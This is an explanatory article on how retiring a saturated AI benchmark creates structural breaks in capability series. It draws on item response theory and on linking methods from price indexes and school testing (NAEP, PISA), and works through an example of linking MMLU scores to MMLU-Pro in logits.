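# Structural breaks in AI capability series when a saturated benchmark is retired

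## Why retiring a benchmark breaks a capability series

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A *capability series* is a list of successive models' scores, ordered by release date and treated as one measure of capability. People use these series to estimate how fast AI is improving and to project how capable it will be in a few years. Researchers also use them in *risk regressions*, which relate a measure of risk, such as the rate of some harmful behaviour, to the model's capability.

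A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. A benchmark is *retired* when people stop running it on new models or stop reporting their scores on it. Retirement sometimes has a date, as when the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models on six benchmarks, ended on 13 March 2025. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, extended the same six benchmarks to models of March 2026, but they had to run some 2,400 models themselves. Continuing the series with scores from a harder benchmark takes far less work.

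Retiring a benchmark creates a *structural break*, which is a lasting change in the level, slope or scatter of the series at some date. In the textbook case, set out in lecture notes from the University of Washington (2003), a straight line relates two variables, and a break is a date at which the line's intercept, its slope or the spread of errors around it changes. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, looked for such dates in US labour productivity and tested the error variance as well as the coefficients.

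A *measurement break* comes from a change of test rather than an unusual change in the models. It differs from a break in productivity, which is supposed to be an event in the economy. The terminology collection Gaois, following an OECD glossary, defines a break in a time series in this narrower sense, as a change in the standards for defining and observing a variable, for instance in classifications or coverage. National statistical offices have long dealt with this problem. *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) notes that offices often leave a survey unchanged as long as possible to keep results comparable, but eventually redesign it anyway. People who track AI have less room to wait, because models saturate the benchmark.

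### The curve between ability and score

How large the break is depends on the curve that connects ability to score. The usual starting point is item response theory, the statistics behind school and aptitude tests. In its simplest version, a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Ability and difficulty are both measured in *logits*, the log-odds of a score p, or ln(p/(1 − p)). A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. With one more logit of ability it solves the item 73% of the time, and with two more, 88%. Each further logit adds less, because the curve of score against ability is S-shaped and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

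*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark's score as the average of a model's success rates over its items, so the score depends on how difficult the items are as well as on the model. Ho and colleagues model the whole benchmark with a single S-curve, score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function above, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness. The steepness reflects how widely the items vary in difficulty. If every item is equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. The curve is shallower if the items range from trivial to very hard, because the model starts passing them a few at a time as its capability increases.

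Ho and colleagues chose the S-curve as the simplest way to join a roughly linear middle to a floor and a ceiling, but it fits fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fitted values explain 81% of the variance on average. Zhang and colleagues plotted the best attainable scores against the logarithm of training compute and found that an S-curve predicted later models slightly better than a more flexible rising curve did. But real curves need not run from 0 to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can keep the top score below 100%.

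The flattening matters most for a series. On the simple curve, an extra logit of ability adds about 25 percentage points at a score of 50%, 7 at 92% and 1 at 99%. This quantity, p(1 − p), is also an item's *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely one answer determines ability. On a test of 200 equally hard items, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.14 logits at a score of 50%, 0.26 at 92% and 0.71 at 99%. Scores near 0% are just as uninformative. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was a much better model. They also note that o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

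Item-level studies show the same pattern. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that the most informative HellaSwag items for a model in training were those with difficulty close to its current ability. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that a large fraction of items provide almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Overconfident difficulty estimates may be part of the cause, since the problem largely disappears once the calculation allows for uncertainty in them. A new test can have room to measure stronger models. Many of the 820 items in *GIM* (2026) are still harder than the strongest system's ability.

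*The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper by Esposito and Zhang (2026), describes this as a life cycle. In their framework, an item discriminates best when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading models, and less if it has leaked into training data. As the models improve, the easy items stop distinguishing between them first, until only the hardest items still do. Once those stop too, the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. The paper assumes that discrimination has a single peak, but item response theory gives the same shape.

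### Breaks in level, slope and scatter

Suppose there are five successive models, each half a logit more able than the last. The old test has difficulty 0, the new one has difficulty 1.5, and both follow the simple curve with α = 1. The maintainer of the series switches to the new test after the third model.

| Model | Ability (logits) | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Series with the switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
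| 1 | 0.5 | 62 | 27 | 62 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73 | 38 | 73 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82 | 50 | 82 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88 | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92 | 73 | 73 |

Progress is steady, yet the series falls by 20 points between the third and fourth models. This is because the third model scores 32 points lower on the new test than on the old one, while the fourth scores only 12 points higher than the third on the new test. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the fourth model was a setback and that the fifth only returned to the level of the second. A risk regression would treat the fall as a loss of capability, although none occurred.

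This is a break in *level*. The new test is harder, so every model scores lower. Adding a constant to the new scores can't repair the break, since the drop is 35 percentage points for the first model, 32 for the third and only 19 for the fifth. The drop shrinks because the old curve was already flattening. In logits it is 1.5 for every model, which is a good reason to join series in logits rather than in percentage points.

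A break in *slope* arises when the new test spreads the models differently. The table already contains one in percentage points, since the step from the fourth model to the fifth is 4 points on the old test and 11 on the new. Converting the scores to logits removes this break, but it would not if the two tests differed in α. If the new test had α = 2, the last two models would score 73% and 88%, a step of one logit instead of the half logit on the old test, and progress would seem to have doubled in speed. If it had α = 0.5, they would score 56% and 62%, and progress would seem to have slowed by half.

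Sun and colleagues show why a slope break can be messier than a stretched scale. Two models that tie on easy questions may be far apart on hard ones, and their gap on a benchmark is the average, over its items, of the gap at each difficulty. They prove that, between two distributions of difficulty, this average gap can change by at most the distance between the distributions (how much of the weight one would have to move, and how far) times the steepest rate at which the models' gap varies with difficulty. The order of the two models may flip if their gap is smaller than that limit, but not if it is larger. Item difficulties are not spread evenly in practice. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, ten of the 25 benchmarks they examined are at a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread.

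If a model improves only in a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, its score may not change, even over repeated runs. The widest such gap covers about 18% of the difficulty scale on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and under 7% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. Switching benchmarks can therefore reveal earlier progress all at once or hide new progress.

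Breaks in *scatter* come from fewer or noisier items. At a score of 50%, the standard error from the number of items alone is about 2 points on a 500-item test and 9 points on a 30-item test. If we treat two runs on the 30-item test as independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of 13 points. That is more than the real step of 11 points in the table, so the weaker model would often score higher. Retirement tends to raise the scatter even if the number of items stays the same, because scores near the old test's ceiling vary less. On a 500-item test, the standard error is only 0.6 points at a score of 98%, and it more than triples when the models drop back to 50% on a harder test of the same size.

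### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made the most systematic count so far. They collected the top five scores on each of 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score it seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call this *stagnation*, which can end when a new kind of model arrives. Conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as a case where stagnation ended this way.

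Their index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are within noise of one another and near 0 when they are well apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

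By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) show high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of them reach 0.9. Two features of the index make that share less reliable than it looks. The formula has no term for the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, for example, gets 0.99 even though its leading models score around 79%. The authors also calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. If all 500 items were counted, the index for MATH-500 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14, which is "low" on their scale. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the 48%, because when they tested this alternative across the whole set, they report that the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), while only 18% of benchmarks stayed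 in the same category.

In the paper's regression on all the properties together, the most consistent predictors of saturation were greater age and fewer items. The result for item count is partly built in, because the number of items enters the saturation index through the standard error. The evidence on age is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The saturated share rises from 43% among benchmarks younger than two years to 55% among those older than five, but that trend is not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of comparable age.

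Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as much as those with multiple choice, and templated questions about as much as free-form ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts were no longer significant after controlling for age. The paper also concludes that keeping test questions private does not protect a benchmark, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

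Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers write down the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. Such a rule is useful for a capability series because it gives people enough warning to run the old and new tests on the same models. Without scores like those in the two middle columns of the table, nobody can work out how much of a fall is due to the change of test.

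## How price indexes and school tests handle a replaced item

Statistical offices face the same problem when they compile a consumer price index. Each month they try to record the prices of the same products in the same shops, but shops keep changing what they sell. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), a review of the US index, cites an estimate from 1995 data that about 4% of price quotations in an average month involved a replacement. Over a year, this came to about 30% of the items meant to stay in the sample. In about a third of these cases, the Bureau of Labor Statistics judged that the new product differed enough in quality to need an adjustment.

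The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of the international manual on consumer price indexes, describes how a statistical office can handle missing prices. If a product is only out of stock, the office estimates its price from similar products until it returns. If the product is gone for good, the price collector chooses a replacement. If the replacement is of the same quality, the office can compare the two prices directly. Otherwise, part of the price gap reflects quality, and the office has to separate that part from inflation. A harder benchmark is like a replacement of different quality, because part of the change in scores comes from the test.

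### The overlap method

The usual solution needs a period in which both products are on sale. If t is that period, the price change from the period before it to the period after it is

I = (old price at t ÷ old price at t−1) × (new price at t+1 ÷ new price at t).

In the IMF's example, the old model costs 25 in January and 28 in February, when it leaves the market. The new model costs 30 in February and 35 in March. The old model's price rises by 12% from January to February, and the new model's rises by 16.7% from February to March. Multiplying the two price ratios gives an index of I = (28/25) × (35/30) = 1.307, a rise of 30.7%. Comparing 35 directly with 25 would give a rise of 40%.

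The same formula can be rearranged as (35/25) × (28/30), where 35/25 is the raw comparison and 28/30 is the correction for quality. The office treats the new model as 30/28 times as good as the old one because that was the ratio of their prices when both were on sale. For a capability series, the overlap is the set of models with scores on both benchmarks, and the link is the conversion that their scores imply.

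The method assumes that the price gap in the overlap period measures only quality. The argument for this is that nobody would pay more for one product than for an equally good one next to it. According to the IMF, people do so anyway when they don't know about the cheaper product, when sellers charge different groups different prices, or when the cheaper product is in short supply. For example, a branded drug may cost more than its generic version because the two are sold to different groups of customers, not because they differ in quality.

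The result also depends on when the prices are compared, because shops often sell off an old model cheaply before it disappears. If the shop in the example had cut the old model's February price from 28 to 26, the formula would give (26/25) × (35/30) = 1.213, a rise of 21% instead of 31%. The discount would make the new model look better than it is, and the index would stay too low from then on, because the old model never returns to its normal price. The opposite error occurs when a shop replaces a product with a better one at the same price. The overlap then shows no quality difference, so the index leaves out the fall in the price of a given quality and ends up too high.

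The IMF advises against waiting to replace a product in a price index until it has few sales left. But price collectors usually keep a product until they can no longer find it, so they switch from a product near the end of its life to one near the start of its own. How much this distorts the index depends on the share of products replaced and on how far their quality-adjusted price changes differ from those of the other products.

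### When there is no overlap

Often nobody recorded the new product's price before the old one disappeared, so the office has to estimate that price for the earlier period. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, explains the most common method in its *HICP recommendation on bridged overlap* (2021), guidance for the EU's harmonised price index. *Bridged overlap* links the old product to the new one using the price changes of products that were on sale throughout.

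| Product | Price in month 3 | Price in month 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 50 | – | – |
| B (new) | 52.76 (estimated) | 58 | 9.92% |
| C | 40 | 42 | 5% |
| D | 30 | 33 | 10% |
| E | 20 | 23 | 15% |

The geometric mean price of C, D and E rises from 28.84 to 31.71, or by 9.92%. The office assumes that B's price rose by the same percentage, so it estimates B's earlier price as 58/1.0992 = 52.76. This is 5.5% more than A's price of 50, so the office concludes that B is 5.5% better. The raw increase of 16% from A to B splits into a price change of 9.9% and a quality change of 5.5%, since 1.099 × 1.055 = 1.16.

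The measured price rise depends on what the office assumes about quality. In this example, average prices rise by 11.4% in the month if the office treats A and B as equally good, and by 7.3% if it attributes the whole gap between 50 and 58 to quality. Bridged overlap gives 9.9%, but the prices alone are not enough to establish that this figure is the closest to the truth.

According to Eurostat, bridged overlap is biased downward if the old product was discounted when it left or the new one entered at an unusually high price. It is biased upward if the new product entered at a low introductory price. These errors can be small in any one month, but they tend to go in the same direction, most often downward, and can add up to extreme results over many years. A study of beer prices in two German online supermarkets, which Eurostat cites, found that an index using bridged overlap fell well below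 one that compared old and new products directly.

To reduce this bias, some statistical offices use *class-mean imputation*. They estimate the price change between the old and new item using only products that were replaced by something comparable or that the office had already adjusted for quality. A new car's price change is then estimated from those of other new cars rather than from models whose prices are falling because they are about to be discontinued.

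When no model has taken both the old test and the new one, a capability series could use a third benchmark that is still running as a bridge. The maintainer of the series could assume that a new model would have gained as much on the retired test as it did on the third benchmark, measured in logits. The estimate would then depend on progress being equal on those two benchmarks, which is hard to check once the retired test is no longer run.

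Offices can also directly estimate how much a quality difference is worth. If a shop replaces a half-kilogram bag of flour with a 0.75-kilogram bag, the office compares prices per kilogram. If a feature that used to cost an extra 300 becomes standard, the office adds 300 to the old price. For products with many features, offices use *hedonic regression*, which uses data on many models of the product to estimate how much each feature adds to the price.

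The IMF illustrates this with British washing machines. A straight line through their prices and capacities has a slope of £117 per kilogram, so a statistical office using it would value a change from a 10-kilogram to a 12-kilogram machine at about £235. But larger machines may differ from smaller ones in other ways. In a regression of log price on capacity alone, an extra kilogram is associated with a price about 19% higher. Adding energy cost, warranty, brand and other features lowers the figure to about 11%. An office that left those features out would attribute too much of a price increase to capacity.

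The equivalent for a benchmark would be to predict its difficulty from features such as the number of answer options or the length of the tasks. This might help if there were no overlap, but the prediction would fail if the new test required a skill that the old ones did not. Price statisticians have the same trouble with products such as the first mobile phones. The National Research Council doubts that any practical technique can handle a product whose main characteristics are entirely new.

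### Chain-linking and chain drift

When an office replaces a whole basket rather than one product, it links the two indexes in a similar way. In an example from the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, the old food index stands at 119.88 in December 2017 and the new one starts at 100 that month. Multiplying the new index by 1.1988 continues the old series, so a later reading of 102 becomes 122.3. Multiplying the old index by 0.8341 instead converts past values to the new scale. *Chain-linking* repeats this at every change of basket and multiplies the links together.

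The IMF prefers a full year of overlap to a single month, because some products are out of season in any given month. The choice can change the published inflation rate. In another of the IMF's examples, prices in January 2018 are 3.5% higher than a year earlier if the office joins the old and new series using December 2017 alone, but 3.2% higher if it uses the average for 2017. The equivalent for AI benchmarks would be to run several models from different developers on both tests, since any one model may do unusually well on one of them.

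Chaining can also give a wrong result when every link is correct. Diewert's *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (2021) shows this with two products over four periods. One costs 1 and sells 100 units in every period. The other goes on sale at half price in the second period, and shoppers stock up.

| Period | Price of sale product | Units sold | Chained Laspeyres index | Chained Fisher index |
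|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.955 | 0.698 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.872 | 0.979 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.872 | 0.979 |

A Laspeyres index measures the change in the cost of the earlier period's purchases when they are repriced at the later period's prices. Between the first two periods, the cost of 10 units of one product and 100 of the other falls from 110 to 105, so the link is 0.955. Between the second and third, the cost of 5,000 units of the first product and 100 of the second rises from 2,600 to 5,100, so the link is 1.962. Multiplying the two links gives a chained index of 1.872, an increase of 87%, although both prices have returned to their original levels.

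This failure to return to 1 is *chain drift*. The Fisher index reduces it by taking the geometric mean of the Laspeyres index and the Paasche index, which uses the later period's purchases. In the example, the Fisher index still ends 2% too low. Its links do not cancel because shoppers use up their stocks in the third period, so sales of the discounted product drop to 1 unit before returning to 10.

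An office can avoid drift by comparing every period with one fixed base period, but the results then depend on the choice of base, and the office can match fewer products as time passes. A *multilateral index* instead uses data from many periods together. In one version, the office takes each period in turn as the base and calculates the geometric mean of the resulting indexes. With Fisher indexes for the four periods above, this gives 0.995 in the third period and exactly 1 in the fourth.

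However, each new period of data can change the estimates for earlier ones. An office that doesn't want to revise its published figures has to calculate the index over a moving window of recent periods and use an extension rule to attach the newest result to the existing series. It can join the windows at the last period they share, join them at an earlier shared period, or average all the possible links, which Diewert considers the safest. Fitting many AI benchmarks jointly, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, involves the same trade-off between using all the data and keeping past values fixed.

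### The NAEP reading anomaly

School tests show that a break can occur even if the questions stay the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. Its 1986 reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell by far more than seemed plausible after only two years. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in the programme's 18 years, and that it delayed publication by at least four months.

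In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, the programme's own statisticians (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) looked for mistakes. They found that 13-year-olds had improved slightly, which made a general decline in reading less likely. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out an effect from changes in how NAEP conducted the test, or estimate the size of such an effect from their data.

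Most members of an expert panel blamed the declines in NAEP scores on the test's design and administration, which they thought might have lowered the scores of poorer students (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, objected that the declines were real.

NAEP then carried out a *bridge study*. In 1988 it gave the test in its 1984 form to one sample of students and in its 1986 form to a comparable one. Since both samples took the test in the same year, a difference between their average scores would measure the effect of the changes to the test, apart from sampling error. This is an overlap in which two similar groups each take one test, instead of one group taking both.

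Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they concluded that reading ability had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop in the 1986 results probably occurred because the test presented questions from 1984 in a different context. Changing the prompt or tools around an unchanged AI benchmark could have a similar effect.

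The evidence supports the panel on the large drop, but a small real decline is still possible. The 1990 report also described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 scores out of its trend. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen is more definite and attributes the apparent decline to changes in procedure rather than in reading achievement.

Zwick and colleagues summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Kolen explains that after the anomaly, NAEP separated its main assessment, which could change with the curriculum, from a long-term trend assessment that kept the same questions and procedures.

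NAEP eventually had to change even the trend assessment. In 2003–04 it ran the old and new procedures side by side and reported both sets of results, which differed by just a few points (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Running two programmes is expensive, and NAEP later postponed the trend assessment planned for 2016 to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons.

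Even unchanged questions can stop measuring the same thing. Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because students had heard about acid rain in the news rather than because they knew more science. AI benchmarks have an equivalent problem when their questions leak into training data.

### PISA's link error

The bridge study's estimate of the effect of changing the test has some error. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, includes this kind of error, called *link error*, when it compares results from different years. Each round repeats some questions from earlier rounds so that statisticians can put the scores on a common scale. The link is inexact because the repeated questions don't all become harder or easier by the same amount, so a different selection of them would have given a slightly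 different link.

In the simplest version, the link error is the standard deviation of these shifts divided by the square root of the number of repeated questions. With 25 questions and a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, it is 0.06 logits. The standard error of a country's change between two rounds is then

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of its two average scores and LE is the link error. If both averages have a standard error of 3 points and the link error is 4 points, the standard error of the change is 5.8 points. Without the link error it would be 4.2. An increase of 10 points would then look statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although it isn't once the link error is included.

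Testing more students reduces SE₁ and SE₂ but not the link error. If the link is 4 points too high, every country's new average is 4 points too high, so the ranking of countries within the new round doesn't change. The error also cancels out of the difference between two countries' changes.

In a capability series, an error in the link between the old and new benchmarks can create a jump in the trend without affecting comparisons between models on the new benchmark. The error grows with repeated replacements. If four links have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2 logits, the combined standard error is 0.4 logits. If each link is instead 0.2 logits too high, the total error is 0.8 logits.

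### Linking two benchmarks in points, ratios or logits

In the five-model example from the previous section, the series switches to a harder test after the third model. Suppose the third model took both tests and scored 82% on the old one and 50% on the new one. The overlap method can then convert the later models' scores to the old scale, but the result depends on whether the link is a number of points, a ratio or a difference in logits.

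| Model | New test (%) | Link in points (%) | Ratio link (%) | Logit link (%) | True score on old test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 4 | 62 | 94 | 102 | 88 | 88 |
| 5 | 73 | 105 | 120 | 92 | 92 |

A link in points adds the third model's gap of 32 points to every later score. This overstates the fourth model's score by 6 points and puts the fifth at an impossible 105%. A ratio link, which follows the price formula, multiplies the new scores by 82/50, or about 1.64, and puts even the fourth model above 100%. A logit link adds 1.5 logits, the third model's gap on that scale, and recovers the true scores.

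A ratio link can work for prices because they have no upper limit. If one washing machine costs 7% more than another, it can still cost 7% more after both prices have doubled, though it need not. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so as models improve and their scores on both tests approach that limit, the ratio between the scores approaches 1. In the example, it falls from 2.31 for the first model to 1.64 for the third and 1.26 for the fifth. A ratio link at the first model instead of the third would give the last two models scores of 144% and 169%.

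The logit link is a ratio link that uses odds instead of percentages. The third model's odds of a correct answer are about 4.5 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one. Odds have no ceiling, and in the example the ratio between the two tests is about 4.5 for every model, so any of the five models would provide about the same link.

This exact agreement depends on both tests having the same steepness. With α = 2, the new test would double the gaps between models, as in the earlier example, and adding 1.5 logits would place the last two at 92% and 97% on the old test instead of 88% and 92%. The link then needs a slope as well as a shift:

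old logit = a + b × new logit.

Estimating a and b takes at least two overlapping models, and they should differ clearly in ability. Here the first three models give a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which again recovers the true scores. We can't tell from a single overlapping model that b differs from 1.

Logits also don't help much if the overlap comes too late. Suppose each test has 200 items and the only sampling error comes from the answers to them. With the third model as the overlap, the link of 1.5 logits has a standard error of about 0.23. If the first three models all took both tests, the average of their links would have a standard error of about 0.13. But if the only overlapping model scored 99% on the old test, the standard error would be 0.79. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 3 logits, too wide to establish that the new test is harder.

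## From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. After its release in 2020 it became the standard test of general knowledge for language models, but the leading models' scores soon clustered near the top. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported that most frontier models released in the first half of 2024 still scored 86% or 87%, and introduced a harder replacement.

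If linking works for any pair of AI benchmarks, it should work for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Both are multiple choice, more than half of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU, and many models of very different strength have scores on both.

### What changed between the two tests

Wang and colleagues first removed easy questions from MMLU by running eight small open models on the test and discarding every question that more than four answered correctly. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42% of the test, including 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added harder problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two research datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.

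MMLU-Pro used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, so that most questions have ten options instead of four. Experts corrected or removed faulty questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged "wrong" options that might be right, and the experts checked those too. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subject groups, with an average of 9.47 options per question.

Slides by Chen, one of the paper's authors, break the total down into 6,810 questions from MMLU and 5,222 new ones. The new questions raised the share of mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering from 15% to 39% and lowered that of history, law and philosophy from 34% to 16%. This affects any link between the two benchmarks because models have different strengths. InternMath-20B-Plus, a model specialised in mathematics, and the general-purpose Llama-2-70B both score about 37% on MMLU-Pro. InternMath-20B-Plus scores 56% in mathematics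 and 21% in history, while Llama-2-70B scores 27% and 46%. Llama-2-70B should score higher on MMLU, where history counts for more, so no single conversion from MMLU-Pro to MMLU can be right for both models.

The same models score 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o falls from 88.7% to 72.6%, and the much weaker Gemma-7B falls from 62.4% to 33.7%. Part of the drop occurs because random guesses are right less often with ten options than with four. If a model knows the answers to a share p\* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, the added options lower its score by 15 × (1 − p\*) points. That accounts for about 2 of the 16 points GPT-4o loses and 7.5 of the 29 Gemma-7B loses. The rest comes from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

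### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models, replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, launched in 2024. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons for the new version. Models had reached the human baseline on several of the old benchmarks, including MMLU. Some newer models had probably trained on test questions or very similar ones. Some benchmarks also contained errors, which other groups had documented for MMLU in particular.

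The resulting measurement break had several causes. The maintainers changed all the benchmarks at once and updated the software that runs them, fixing inconsistent example questions and adding support for the chat format that many models use. They also stopped averaging raw scores and instead rescaled each benchmark before averaging, so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 100. A raw score of 30% becomes 22 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing earns about 10%, but only 7 on a test with four options.

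The rescaling makes benchmarks within the new leaderboard easier to compare, but it made comparisons between the two leaderboard versions more confusing. In raw scores, MMLU-Pro looked harder than GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options, but after rescaling, GPQA was harder. If a model scores 60.5% on MMLU and 36.9% on MMLU-Pro, its raw score falls by 24 points, but comparing its raw MMLU score with its rescaled MMLU-Pro score of 29.9 would show a fall of 31 points.

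Hugging Face kept the old results in an archive, so many models have scores on both benchmarks. The maintainers plotted MMLU-Pro scores against the old MMLU scores and found them "reasonably correlated", but they did not estimate a conversion between the two.

### Estimating a link from nine models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) has the data for such a conversion. It reports scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro for ten models from several developers. Nine of the models used *chain of thought* on both tests, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The tenth, Nemotron 4 340B, did not use it on MMLU, so it is left out here.

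The first step is to correct each score for guessing. If a model knows a share p\* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is p = p\* + g(1 − p\*), where g is the chance of guessing correctly. Solving for p\* gives

p\* = (p − g)/(1 − g),

with g = 0.25 for MMLU and g = 0.10 for MMLU-Pro. This is the same rescaling that Hugging Face uses. The second step is to convert p\* to logits, since a constant link in percentage points would push strong models past 100%.

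Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scores 79.9% on MMLU and 56.3% on MMLU-Pro. Its corrected scores are (0.799 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.732 and (0.563 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.514. In logits these are 1.00 and 0.06, so the link estimated from this model is 0.95 (rounded after subtracting). The table shows the same calculation for all nine models.

| Model | MMLU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU (corrected logits) | MMLU-Pro (corrected logits) | Link |
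|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.5 | 36.9 | −0.11 | −0.85 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.8 | 49.2 | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0 | 48.3 | 0.58 | −0.30 | 0.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79.9 | 56.3 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 (0125) | 85.4 | 64.8 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.0 | 66.4 | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 77.0 | 1.69 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 405B | 88.6 | 73.3 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
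| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 74.0 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The average link is 0.83 logits. Without the correction for guessing, it would be 1.02, so guessing accounts for almost a fifth of the apparent difference in difficulty.

The correction is only approximate. Some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options, so the true chance of guessing correctly is closer to 11%, but using that figure would raise Mixtral's link by only 0.02. A bigger problem is that models often rule out some options before guessing. Ruling out two wrong options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50% on MMLU, but only from 10% to 12.5% on MMLU-Pro. The correction also cannot be applied to models that score at or below chance, because their corrected scores are zero or negative and have no logit.

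The links have a standard deviation of 0.13 between models. Dividing by the square root of nine gives a link error of 0.04.

Sampling error alone would be much smaller. The standard error of a score in logits is about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions. For Mixtral, this is 0.021 on MMLU and 0.018 on MMLU-Pro. The correction for guessing stretches the scale, which increases both slightly, and the standard error of Mixtral's link is about 0.03. For the average of nine models, it would be 0.01, a quarter of the link error above.

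Most of the scatter comes from real differences in how models respond to the two tests, so a better link would need more models rather than longer tests.

Models' differing strengths across subjects probably explain part of the scatter, and prompt wording may explain much of the rest. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, scores generally varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro. For a model that scores 80% on MMLU, 4.5 points is about 0.3 logits. If the MMLU prompt happens to suit a model, its link can therefore be well above average.

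### Weak and strong models

If the two tests spread models out equally, the link should be the same for weak and strong models. It averages 0.81 (standard error 0.07) for the four models below 80% on MMLU and 0.85 (standard error 0.06) for the five above 85%. The difference is well within the error.

Fitting a straight line says the same thing in terms of slopes. The best fit is

MMLU logit = 0.83 + 1.01 × MMLU-Pro logit,

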